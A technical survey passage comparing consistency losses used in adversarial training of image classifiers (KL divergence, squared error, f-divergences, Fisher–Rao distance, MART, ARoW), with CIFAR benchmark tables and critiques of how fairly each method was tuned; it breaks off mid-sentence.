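Squared error and KL divergence behave almost the same when a perturbation changes the model's prediction moderately. When it flips a confident prediction to a confident prediction of another class, the gradient of squared error with respect to the perturbed logit is about 25 times smaller than that of KL divergence. Squared error is then 1.88, close to its maximum of 2, so the loss is large but nearly flat.

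Squared error gives the network little correction on the images where the attack succeeds most completely, which might reduce robustness. But it also pulls the correct clean prediction towards the wrong one less than half as strongly as KL does, which might preserve clean accuracy, and it may keep a few hopeless images from dominating the update. The attack during training is largely unaffected because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

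Unsquared distances shift correction towards mild changes even more than squared error does. The gradient of the ℓ2 distance is the squared-error gradient divided by twice the distance, which gives −0.311 in the running example and −0.014 in the extreme case. A mild change therefore gets over 20 times as much correction as a confident flip, compared with about seven times for squared error.

### Comparing eight losses

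Pang and colleagues tested eight losses in PGD-AT, where the loss compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three initial learning rates. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 10-step PGD, in per cent. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence based on KL whose square root is a distance.

| Loss | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.01 |
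|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 82.74 / 53.02 | 83.21 / 51.52 | 82.65 / 47.45 |
| Squared error | 80.59 / 54.63 | 83.38 / 54.01 | 81.43 / 51.13 |
| Squared ℓ1 distance | 79.87 / 50.96 | 81.49 / 52.00 | 81.26 / 47.51 |
| JS divergence | 79.41 / 51.75 | 81.27 / 51.85 | 80.12 / 49.10 |
| ℓ2 distance | 75.91 / 52.16 | 77.98 / 52.74 | 78.45 / 51.13 |
| ℓ1 distance | 58.51 / 43.87 | 64.88 / 46.77 | 70.02 / 47.76 |
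| ℓ∞ distance | 58.34 / 43.71 | 59.75 / 45.02 | 65.65 / 46.36 |
| Square root of JS | 53.06 / 40.08 | 55.27 / 41.86 | 68.50 / 46.49 |

The true distances perform poorly, although Theorem 1 applies to them directly. Pang and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the distances' sublinear growth, which is consistent with the small gradients when a prediction flips confidently from one class to another. Squaring the distances raises clean accuracy by 3 to 26 points, depending on the learning rate. The ℓ2 distance performs best of the four, and it loses more clean accuracy than robustness.

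Squared error is more robust than KL at all three rates, but KL has higher clean accuracy at two of them. Theorem 2 also covers the squared ℓ1 distance and JS divergence, but neither reaches KL's best PGD accuracy of 53.02%. Squared error must therefore work well for a more specific reason than being a convex function of a distance.

### Squared error in TRADES

The main comparison used AutoAttack and five runs per setting, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures are means and standard deviations.

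| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | KL | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| PGD-AT | Squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14% | 49.57 ± 0.28% |

In TRADES, replacing KL divergence with squared error raises clean accuracy by 2.03 points, far more than the variation between runs. It raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.30 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the squared-error runs. In PGD-AT, squared error clearly improves robustness, by 1.02 points, but does not improve clean accuracy. Clipping the loss values at a threshold adds little to clean accuracy or robustness.

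The comparison changes more than the consistency term. The squared-error runs used an initial learning rate of 0.05, while the KL runs used 0.1. Using different rates is defensible because the PGD-AT test had suggested a different one for each loss, but nobody had tuned them for TRADES. The paper's definition of TRADES also uses the same function for the clean term, so squared error replaces the clean cross-entropy as well. The gain in clean accuracy could come from either term.

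Both losses used β = 6. If squared error regularises less than KL at that value, clean accuracy should rise somewhat. Lowering β under KL can also raise clean accuracy at the expense of robustness. In a test by Wang and colleagues with a million generated images, lowering β from 6 to 3 under KL raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.20 points. That ratio may not hold for a ResNet-18 trained without generated images, where gaining robustness usually means losing more clean accuracy. A fair test would vary β for both losses and compare the resulting curves.

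### Larger networks and generated images

The most quoted result uses a WRN-28-10 and a million generated images. The KL baseline of Rebuffi and colleagues has 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. Squared error with β = 4 reaches 88.10% and 61.51%, gains of 2.13 and 0.78 points.

Several differences between the two recipes complicate this comparison:

- **Training length.** The KL network trained for 800 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, and the squared-error network for 400 epochs with batches of 512. This should favour KL.
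- **Selection.** Rebuffi and colleagues trained two networks per setting and kept the better one on validation images. In repeated runs, squared error with β = 4 averaged 87.89% and 61.11%, so the headline figures are a little above its typical result.
- **Label smoothing.** The public KL code spreads a tenth of each label's probability over all the classes, and the squared-error runs do not. Under KL, Wang and colleagues found that this smoothing added 0.72 points of clean accuracy and 0.52 under AutoAttack.
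- **CutMix.** This augmentation pastes part of one training image into another. Pang and colleagues left it out because its effect seemed to depend on the implementation, and compared their networks with KL networks that also lacked it.

Whether CutMix is used greatly affects the result. The next table adds the KL networks trained with CutMix, which are the stronger baselines. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

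| Setting | KL, no CutMix | Squared error, β = 4 | KL with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97 / 60.73 | 88.10 / 61.51 | 87.33 / 60.73 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 88.57 / 63.74 | 88.54 / 64.20 |
| CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, WRN-28-10 | 90.24 / 77.37 | 90.83 / 78.10 | 91.79 / 78.69 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.18 / 30.81 | 62.08 / 31.40 | 62.41 / 32.06 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 63.99 / 33.65 | 63.56 / 34.64 |

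Without CutMix, KL has lower clean accuracy than squared error in every row, by up to 3.53 points. With CutMix, KL is more robust in four of the five rows, and the clean accuracies are within a point of each other. KL was also trained for twice as many epochs, so this does not show that KL is the better loss, only that an ordinary change to the training recipe can produce as large a gain as changing the loss.

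A closer match comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues tested how a diffusion model's sampling method affects adversarial training. They used KL with β = 5 throughout and worked from the same PyTorch code as Pang and colleagues, with a WRN-28-10, a million generated images and no CutMix. They measured image quality by FID, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. The images in the squared-error experiment had an FID of about 3.28, which is between two of the values Wang and colleagues measured.

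| Loss | FID of the images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 5 | 4.03 | 87.82% | 61.29% |
| Squared error, β = 4 (mean) | 3.28 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| KL, β = 5 | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |

The two losses perform almost equally well. The comparison is indirect because the images came from different generators and FID reduces their quality to one number. Still, it suggests that most of the 2.13-point gain over the 2021 baseline came from differences in the code and settings, and little from squared error.

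### What later recipes use

Pang himself returned to KL as a co-author of the 2023 paper. With 50 million generated images and a WRN-70-16, its KL version of TRADES reached 93.25% clean accuracy and a record 70.69% under AutoAttack. Squared error had reached 88.57% and 63.74% on the same architecture in 2022, but with a million lower-quality images and a fifth as many epochs, so the difference doesn't show which loss is better. Bartoldson and colleagues then raised the record to 74% under AutoAttack by following the 2023 recipe, including KL, β = 5 and label smoothing, on 300 million generated images.

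A form of squared error returned in 2025 in the Generalized KL loss of Cui, Zhu and colleagues. The equal-weight version of this loss beat KL in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its squared error compares logits, which do not saturate as probabilities do, so the gradient stays strong when a perturbation flips the prediction with high confidence. Its cross-entropy part keeps KL's full gradient on the perturbed prediction. The result therefore supports adding a squared error to KL's correction of the perturbed prediction, rather than replacing KL with squared error between probabilities.

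KL also remains a common baseline in 2026. *TASER* (2026), which tests adding a smoothness penalty to several training objectives, uses the same KL-based TRADES baseline as Teymourian and colleagues.

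## What do other divergences and metrics change?

For small changes in the prediction, most alternatives to KL divergence differ from it only in weight, which adjusting β can correct. They differ more when an attack changes the prediction a lot, especially when it turns a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one. On CIFAR-10, the tested alternatives usually improve AutoAttack accuracy over TRADES by less than two percentage points, and in several experiments the new method was tuned more than the baseline.

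### Small changes

KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ qᵢ φ(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives KL(p‖q), and −log t gives KL(q‖p). The choice (√t − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of p and q from their midpoint, is also a member.

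Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, build on a classical result that all smooth f-divergences agree to second order. The derivation is short:

1. Write each ratio pᵢ/qᵢ as 1 + uᵢ, where uᵢ = (pᵢ − qᵢ)/qᵢ.
2. For small uᵢ, φ(1 + uᵢ) is approximately φ′(1)uᵢ + ½φ″(1)uᵢ².
3. Multiply by qᵢ and add up the classes. The φ′(1) terms cancel, because both sets of probabilities sum to one.
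4. Replace the remaining qᵢ in the denominator by pᵢ, which only changes terms of third order.

The result is

D(p‖q) ≈ ½ φ″(1) Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ

Only the number φ″(1) depends on the divergence. It is 1 for KL in either direction, ½ for squared Hellinger and ¼ for Jensen–Shannon.

The sum is approximately the variance of the logit changes across the classes, weighted by the clean probabilities. For KL, half this variance exactly equals the value of the squared-error part of the decoupled loss of Cui and colleagues. In pixel space, the approximation is ½ φ″(1) δᵀFδ, where δ is the change to the image and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the prediction changes in each direction. All these divergences therefore share the same worst attack direction for small changes.

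The next table gives the common measures for three changes in prediction. The small change moves the clean prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.68, 0.22, 0.1), and the running example moves it to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The confident flip, the extreme case from earlier, moves (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The formula for the Fisher–Rao distance appears below, and the Rényi divergence of order ½ is −2 log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ).

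| Measure | Small change | Running example | Confident flip | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(clean‖perturbed) | 0.00123 | 0.208 | 4.447 | None |
| KL(perturbed‖clean) | 0.00126 | 0.234 | 4.447 | None |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.00031 | 0.054 | 0.630 | 0.693 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.00062 | 0.109 | 1.584 | 2 |
| Rényi, order ½ | 0.00062 | 0.112 | 3.141 | None |
| Fisher–Rao, squared | 0.00249 | 0.441 | 7.412 | 9.870 |
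| Fisher–Rao | 0.050 | 0.664 | 2.723 | 3.142 |
| Squared error | 0.0008 | 0.18 | 1.882 | 2 |
| ℓ1 distance | 0.04 | 0.6 | 1.94 | 2 |

The approximation gives a KL of 0.00129 for the small change, about 5% too high. It gives 0.289 for the running example, 39% too high, and 47.5 for the confident flip, more than ten times the true value.

### Why β needs retuning

The first column shows how to convert β from one measure to another. Jensen–Shannon is a quarter of KL for small changes, so it needs β = 24 to match KL at β = 6. Squared Hellinger and the Rényi divergence need 12, and squared Fisher–Rao needs 3. Swapping KL for Jensen–Shannon while leaving β at 6 in effect cuts the consistency term to a quarter of its strength.

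No value of β makes squared error match KL, because squared error does not divide by pᵢ. Moving 0.02 of probability from the first class to the third, which has a clean probability of 0.1, increases KL nearly twice as much as moving it to the second, which has 0.2. Squared error is the same for both moves. KL therefore penalises changes in unlikely classes more heavily, even when those classes have little chance of becoming the predicted label.

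The plain distances cannot match KL either, because they put relatively more weight on mild changes. Between the small change and the running example, KL grows about 170-fold, while the ℓ1 distance grows only 15-fold.

An experiment by Jamoussi and Kountouris illustrates the problem of comparing divergences at a fixed weight. They used skewed Jensen–Shannon divergences, which replace the midpoint with the mixture (1 − α)p + αq and weight the two KL terms by 1 − α and α. For small changes the coefficient is α(1 − α)/2, which is largest in the symmetric case, α = ½. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on four image datasets, with nine values of α and nine random seeds each, and accuracy was best near α = ½.

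They kept every other setting fixed, so the penalty at α = 0.1 had only 36% of its strength at α = ½. They attribute the result to this difference in strength and see no separate reason in it to prefer a symmetric divergence. The experiment also used random masking of 2% of the input rather than an adversarial attack. They conclude that second-order analysis gives no basis for choosing a divergence, and that any difference must come from higher-order terms or from properties such as symmetry and boundedness.

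### Large and confident changes

The measures in the next table are scaled to match KL on small changes, so that they can be compared fairly on large ones. The table shows the gradient on the true class's logit for the confident flip. A negative value on the perturbed side is the desired correction, and a positive value on the clean side lowers a probability that was right.

| Measure | Factor | Clean logit | Perturbed logit |
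|---|---|---|---|
| KL(clean‖perturbed) | 1 | 0.135 | −0.970 |
| KL(perturbed‖clean) | 1 | 0.970 | −0.090 |
| Rényi, order ½ | 2 | 1.008 | −0.932 |
| Fisher–Rao, squared | ½ | 0.292 | −0.270 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2 | 0.210 | −0.194 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4 | 0.103 | −0.091 |

In the running example, the same six measures behave almost identically, with gradients of 0.25 to 0.30 on the clean logit and −0.30 to −0.32 on the perturbed one. In the confident flip, their gradients differ by a factor of ten. The bounded measures flatten out near their upper limit, so they correct the perturbed prediction only weakly. The Rényi divergence is symmetric but unbounded, and it shifts both predictions strongly. Forward KL is the only one of the six that strongly corrects the wrong prediction while changing the right one little.

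Confident flips may be uncommon, because adversarially trained networks tend to make low-confidence predictions. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* reports average top probabilities on clean images as low as 0.37 for one network. If most changes resemble the running example, the choice of divergence can have only a modest effect.

Like KL, the other measures are all zero when the two predictions agree, so none of them adds a penalty for staying near the decision boundary.

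### Fisher–Rao distance

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, replaced KL with the square of the Fisher–Rao distance and called the method FIRE. The distance has a geometric meaning. If each probability is replaced by twice its square root, every prediction becomes a point on a sphere of radius 2. The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between two such points along the sphere:

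d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) )

In the running example, the sum is 0.945 and the distance is 0.664. The distance is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality and never exceeds π.

On a toy problem with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, FIRE reached every optimal compromise between clean and robust accuracy as the weight of the penalty varied, while TRADES missed a segment of them. This was a single randomly drawn problem, so it shows that the losses can behave differently but not how often they do.

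The main image experiments used five runs per setting and a WRN-34-10.

| Dataset | Consistency term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KL | 85.84 ± 0.31% | 50.47 ± 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared Hellinger | 85.96 ± 0.28% | 50.52 ± 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared Fisher–Rao | 85.98 ± 0.09% | 51.45 ± 0.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 59.62 ± 0.42% | 25.89 ± 0.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared Hellinger | 60.79 ± 0.88% | 25.58 ± 0.27% |
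| CIFAR-100 | Squared Fisher–Rao | 61.03 ± 0.21% | 26.42 ± 0.21% |

FIRE gains 0.98 points over TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it gains 0.53 points under AutoAttack and 1.41 points of clean accuracy. But Picot and colleagues did not tune the two losses equally. They chose a weight of 12 for FIRE so that its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would match that of TRADES, and left TRADES at β = 6 with training settings that differ from those of the original TRADES paper. In a separate table of published methods, TRADES reached 84.79% clean accuracy and 52.12% under AutoAttack, which is more robust than FIRE but 1.19 points lower in clean accuracy.

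For small changes, a weight of 12 on the squared Fisher–Rao distance is equivalent to β = 24 under KL. FIRE should therefore regularise about four times as strongly as TRADES, but the two networks have the same clean accuracy. The conversion factors can provide a starting point for a search over β, but cannot replace the search.

The most informative comparison is in the appendix to Picot and colleagues' paper, where they trained a ResNet-18 with each loss at regularisation weights from 0 to 50 and averaged two runs. FIRE and KL performed alike at clean accuracies below 80%. Above 80%, FIRE had up to one percentage point more clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. KL reached a higher peak robust accuracy than FIRE (44.21% against 43.57%), but its clean accuracy at that peak was lower (78.69% against 81.23%). FIRE therefore seems slightly better when clean accuracy has priority, and KL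 when robustness does.

The gap between Fisher–Rao and Hellinger is harder to explain. Both depend only on the sum Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), so the same perturbed image maximises both, and their gradients with respect to the logits point in the same direction. When the two are scaled to match for small changes, squared Fisher–Rao differs only in giving up to 57% more weight to images whose predictions change a lot. A difference in overall regularisation strength could account for the 0.93 points between them on CIFAR-10. Squared Hellinger is about a quarter of squared Fisher–Rao for small changes, and the paper does not report the regularisation weight used in the Hellinger runs.

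FIRE also took about 20% less time to train, at 11 hours instead of 13 hours 49 minutes. Picot and colleagues presume this is because their loss has five operations and KL has six. That seems unlikely, since almost all the computation is in the network. A more likely cause is a difference in the code, such as recomputing the clean prediction at every attack step.

### Bregman divergences

KL and squared error also belong to a common family, the Bregman divergences. For a convex function ψ,

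Δ(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ⟨∇ψ(q), p − q⟩

The Bregman divergence from p to q is the height of a convex function ψ at p above its tangent at q. It equals KL(p‖q) when ψ is the negative entropy, and squared error when ψ is the sum of squared probabilities.

*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses this picture to argue that adversarial training works better when its loss is easier to minimise. It proves that if one prediction lies on the straight line between two others, the KL divergence across the whole gap is at least the sum of the divergences across its two parts. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the true class a probability of 0.7 on the clean image and 0.4 on the perturbed one. The PGD-AT loss is then 0.916, while the TRADES loss with β = 1 is 0.357 + 0.184 = 0.541.

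A smaller loss is not automatically a better one, since the inequality says nothing about which network the loss produces. Wu and colleagues therefore tested two methods based on the idea:

- **FAIT** splits the consistency term again. It saves the perturbed image x* after two of the ten attack steps and replaces KL(f(x)‖f(x′)) with KL(f(x)‖f(x*)) + KL(f(x*)‖f(x′)).
- **MER** keeps the TRADES loss and adds a reward for high entropy in the clean prediction, which discourages confidence.

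TRADES and both new methods were tested at the same seven values of β, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and three runs each, which makes this the fairest comparison among the alternatives in this section. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| β | TRADES | FAIT | MER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.62 / 46.92 | 84.98 / 46.84 | 87.14 / 44.22 |
| 6 | 81.45 / 48.04 | 83.20 / 48.82 | 85.64 / 46.58 |
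| 9 | 79.42 / 48.53 | 81.37 / 49.40 | 84.69 / 47.82 |
| 12 | 77.91 / 48.20 | 80.31 / 49.41 | 83.52 / 48.71 |
| 21 | 75.03 / 47.64 | 77.18 / 48.72 | 81.23 / 49.04 |

At β = 6, MER is 1.46 points less robust than TRADES but has 4.19 points higher clean accuracy. Both MER and FAIT are more robust than TRADES when β is chosen so that clean accuracy is nearly equal. MER at β = 12 is 1.79 points more robust than TRADES at β = 3, and FAIT at β = 9 is 1.36 points more robust than TRADES at β = 6.

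The new methods still have some advantage in tuning, because Wu and colleagues also searched each method's additional settings. For example, varying the step at which x* is saved gave AutoAttack accuracies from 48.46% to 49.41% at β = 12, and the lowest of these is no better than the best TRADES result.

FAIT and MER also improve robust accuracy when squared error replaces KL, but the gains are smaller. Squared error alone, at β = 4, reached 49.04% under AutoAttack with 83.94% clean accuracy. Adding FAIT raised robust accuracy to 49.48%, and adding MER raised it to 49.42%, but each lowered clean accuracy by more than a percentage point.

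The theoretical bound is linked to the cross-entropy version of TRADES, which penalises the same entropy that MER rewards. MER still improves on TRADES, so the bound is a poor guide to which loss will train the more robust network.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence between two attacked copies

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare predictions on two attacked copies of the same training image. The method makes two random variations of each image, for instance by cropping or changing the colours, and attacks each one separately. It then halves the softmax temperature, which doubles every logit and sharpens the predictions, and penalises the divergence between the two predictions. The method adds this penalty to the PGD-AT or TRADES loss, so TRADES keeps its KL term.

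On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10, the addition raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 46.17% to 51.94% at the end of training, but only from 53.02% to 53.11% at each network's best epoch. The method mainly prevents robust overfitting, and early stopping achieves nearly the same result.

Most of the benefit comes from stronger image augmentation rather than the Jensen–Shannon term. In a test with PGD-AT on a smaller network, stronger augmentation alone raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.86% to 55.18%, and the Jensen–Shannon term added another 1.20 points. The main baselines lacked this augmentation and used only random crops and flips.

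The paper also tried other divergences in the added penalty, using TRADES as the base loss and a PreActResNet-18 as the model. The results are from the end of training.

| Added penalty | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.87% | 50.83% | 46.32% |
| Squared error | 83.05% | 54.32% | 47.30% |
| KL | 82.70% | 53.58% | 43.25% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 83.63% | 55.00% | 47.68% |

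KL is the only penalty that lowers AutoAttack accuracy, although it raises accuracy under PGD. The KL network has an average top probability of 0.37, while the others are above 0.56. The paper conjectures that such low confidence makes a network vulnerable to AutoAttack. The MER results weaken that explanation, because MER also discourages confidence but raises AutoAttack accuracy.

The table does not isolate the effect of the divergence. In the paper's formulas, only the Jensen–Shannon version sharpens the predictions, and the paper reports no separate weights for the others. For small changes, Jensen–Shannon is about a quarter as strong as KL, but the sharpening doubles the logits, which roughly quadruples the penalty and makes the two similar. The 4.43-point difference between them therefore more likely comes from the sharpening or from their behaviour on large changes. The result also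 comes from comparing predictions on two attacked copies, neither of which is a reliable target, so it may not apply to the usual comparison with a clean prediction.

### A standard-deviation term

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, keep the KL term and add a reward for a clear margin on the perturbed image. With q for the perturbed prediction, y for the true class and C for the number of classes, the reward is

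M = √( Σₖ (qₖ − q_y)² / (C − 1) )

This measure resembles a standard deviation, but uses the spread around the true class's probability instead of the mean. A prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.55, and a uniform one scores 0. The reward applies only when the true class has the highest probability, because otherwise a larger spread could mean a more confident mistake. The perturbed prediction in the running example, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), therefore receives no reward.

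Each result below is the mean of three runs, with clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | TRADES | TRADES with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.65 / 48.96 | 82.04 / 50.80 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 84.70 / 53.07 | 85.37 / 54.21 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.96 / 24.65 | 60.68 / 26.45 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 49.11 / 16.82 | 51.77 / 19.71 |

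The gains are larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.2 points under AutoAttack. The same reward improves PGD-AT by 1.61 points on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, so its benefit does not depend on a KL term in the loss.

Fakorede and colleagues tuned the weight of the reward on validation data but left the baselines' method-specific settings as originally published, so the comparison may favour their method. Their sweep of the weight partly addresses this concern. With PGD-AT on a WRN-34-10, weights from 1 to 4 gave between 53.16% and 53.57% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.92% without the reward, so the gain does not depend on a single weight. They did not sweep β for TRADES.

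This reward pushes in the opposite direction from MER. One MER variant rewards entropy on the perturbed image and reached 48.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the best TRADES result in the same experiments. Making perturbed predictions more confident and making them less confident can't both be right, unless the right choice depends on β, which was 21 for MER.

### Changing the attack instead of the loss

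The second-order expansion also suggests finding perturbed images by following the leading eigenvector of F. Virtual adversarial training estimates this direction, while *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes it exactly. On CIFAR-10, F is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, but the same eigenvector can be computed from a 10 × 10 matrix with one row and column per class.

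Their method, SCP, takes a single step along the signs of this eigenvector and then trains with cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed images, without a consistency term. A second method, SPP, runs a multi-step attack on the sum of cross-entropy and KL and trains the same way. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Curvature is the median of the largest eigenvalue of F. A low value means the prediction changes slowly even in the most sensitive direction.

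| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| SPP | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| SCP | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

These robust accuracies are not comparable with the others in this section, which use the ℓ∞ norm at about 8/255. Wei and colleagues also report a single learning rate and batch size, and they report no separate tuning for the baselines.

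Curvature is a poor predictor of robustness. TRADES has twice the curvature of PGD-AT and is 2.56 points more robust, while SCP has a quarter of the curvature of SPP and is only 0.32 points more robust. The expansion describes only the area close to an image, and an attack can go well beyond it. The expansion also gives δ and −δ the same value, so it does not show which of the two moves the image towards the decision boundary.

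Divergences have another use in adversarial training that is easy to confuse with the consistency term. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, apply an f-divergence to the attacker's choice of perturbations and do not compare predictions at all. Their attacker spreads each image over the whole perturbation budget according to some probability distribution, and pays a penalty η times the divergence of that distribution from a uniform one. With KL as the divergence, the worst-case loss becomes

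η · log E[ exp(loss/η) ]

where E averages over uniformly random perturbations. Suppose that half the perturbations give a loss of 0.357 and half give 0.916. The formula gives 0.847 for η = 0.1 and 0.675 for η = 1. As η shrinks, the value approaches the worst case of 0.916, and as η grows, it approaches the average of 0.637. In this method the divergence controls how adversarial the attack is, and it could be combined with any of the consistency terms above.

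## What should the perturbed prediction be compared with, and how strongly?

TRADES compares each perturbed prediction with the network's own clean prediction, which may be wrong, and gives every image the same weight β. Later methods change the target, vary the weight from image to image, or compare internal features instead of predictions. The better ones beat TRADES by about 0.5 to 2.5 points under AutoAttack, while others beat it only under PGD. The AutoAttack gains are not much larger than those a better training recipe can add.

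### When the clean prediction is wrong

Suppose the first of three classes is correct, but the network predicts p = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on the clean image. On the perturbed image it predicts q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which is still wrong but gives the correct class more probability. This can happen because the TRADES attack searches for a large change from the clean prediction in any direction.

The gradient of the KL term on the perturbed logits is q − p, or (0.2, −0.2, 0). Multiplying by β = 6 gives (1.2, −1.2, 0), so a training step lowers the true class's logit on the perturbed image and raises the wrong class's. PGD-AT compares the same prediction with the label, which gives a gradient of −0.6 on the true class's logit, so a training step raises that logit.

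TRADES partly repairs the damage through the clean image, where the cross-entropy and the KL term both raise the true class's logit, with gradients of −0.80 and −0.95. Once the clean prediction is right, the target is right too, so the damage lasts only for images that the network keeps getting wrong. These are probably more common on CIFAR-100, where TRADES networks misclassify around 40% of clean test images, than on CIFAR-10, where they misclassify about 15%.

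### More weight where the clean prediction is unsure

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, introduced misclassification-aware adversarial training, or MART. The paper starts from the fact that the usual definition of an adversarial example covers only images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write the MART loss for one image as

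−log q_y − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of q_k) + β · (1 − p_y) · KL(p‖q)

where y is the true class. The first term is the PGD-AT loss. The second adds a penalty on the probability of the strongest wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y then scales the consistency term by how unsure the network is of the true class on the clean image. With β = 6, the effective weight is 0.12 when p_y = 0.98, and 4.8 when p_y = 0.2.

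MART therefore weights consistency most heavily where the clean prediction is the worst target. The label terms can offset a wrong target only up to a point. In the example, the two label terms give the true class's perturbed logit a gradient of −1.00 and the consistency term gives it +0.96, which leaves a very slight push in the right direction. If p_y were 0.1 instead of 0.2, with the difference going to the wrong class, the consistency term would outweigh the label terms and the total would be +0.62.

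### More weight on vulnerable images

Yang and colleagues base the weight on the perturbed prediction instead. They call their method anti-robust weighted regularisation, or ARoW, and derive it from a bound for any number of classes. Robust error is at most the natural error plus the share of images for which

- the worst perturbation changes the predicted class, and
- the true class then has a probability below ½.

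The second condition tightens the bound. With two classes the bound is exact, because a misclassified image becomes correctly classified when its predicted label flips, so the condition keeps it from being counted twice.

To get a trainable loss, they replace the first condition with λ · KL(p‖q) and the second with 2(1 − q_y), which is at least 1 whenever q_y is at most ½. The loss is

CE(smoothed y, p) + 2λ · (1 − q_y) · KL(p‖q)

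ARoW's KL term breaks the guarantee, as it does in TRADES, and its target is still the network's own clean prediction. With 2λ = 6, the gradient on the true class's perturbed logit in the example is +0.58, so a gradient descent step lowers this logit when it should raise it. This effect is about half as strong as in TRADES.

Yang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 three times with each method. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent on clean inputs, under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack, in that order.

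| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.02 / 57.50 / 53.98 | 62.20 / 32.27 / 28.66 |
| TRADES | 85.86 / 56.79 / 54.31 | 62.23 / 33.45 / 29.07 |
| MART | 83.17 / 57.84 / 51.84 | 59.76 / 33.37 / 29.68 |
| GAIR-AT | 85.44 / 67.27 / 46.41 | 62.25 / 30.55 / 24.19 |
| ARoW | 87.65 / 58.38 / 55.15 | 62.38 / 34.74 / 30.42 |

ARoW remains more robust than TRADES under AutoAttack, by 0.84 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.35 on CIFAR-100, with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MART is 1.05 points ahead of TRADES under PGD but 2.47 behind under AutoAttack. *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar reversal, with MART 2.16 points ahead under 50-step PGD and 2.30 behind under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, MART is slightly more robust than TRADES under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 2.47 points lower.

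ARoW's gain may not come entirely from the weight, because ARoW also smooths the labels in its clean term, while the TRADES baseline uses ordinary cross-entropy. In the 2023 experiments with generated images described earlier, label smoothing alone added 0.52 points to TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack. Other small settings matter as much. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* changed only the weight decay of TRADES, from 0.0002 to 0.0005, and measured 53.94% under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10, up from about 53%, which put TRADES back among the top entries of the 2020 AutoAttack ranking.

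GAIR-AT shows how badly weighting can go wrong. It weights the PGD-AT cross-entropy, not a consistency term, by

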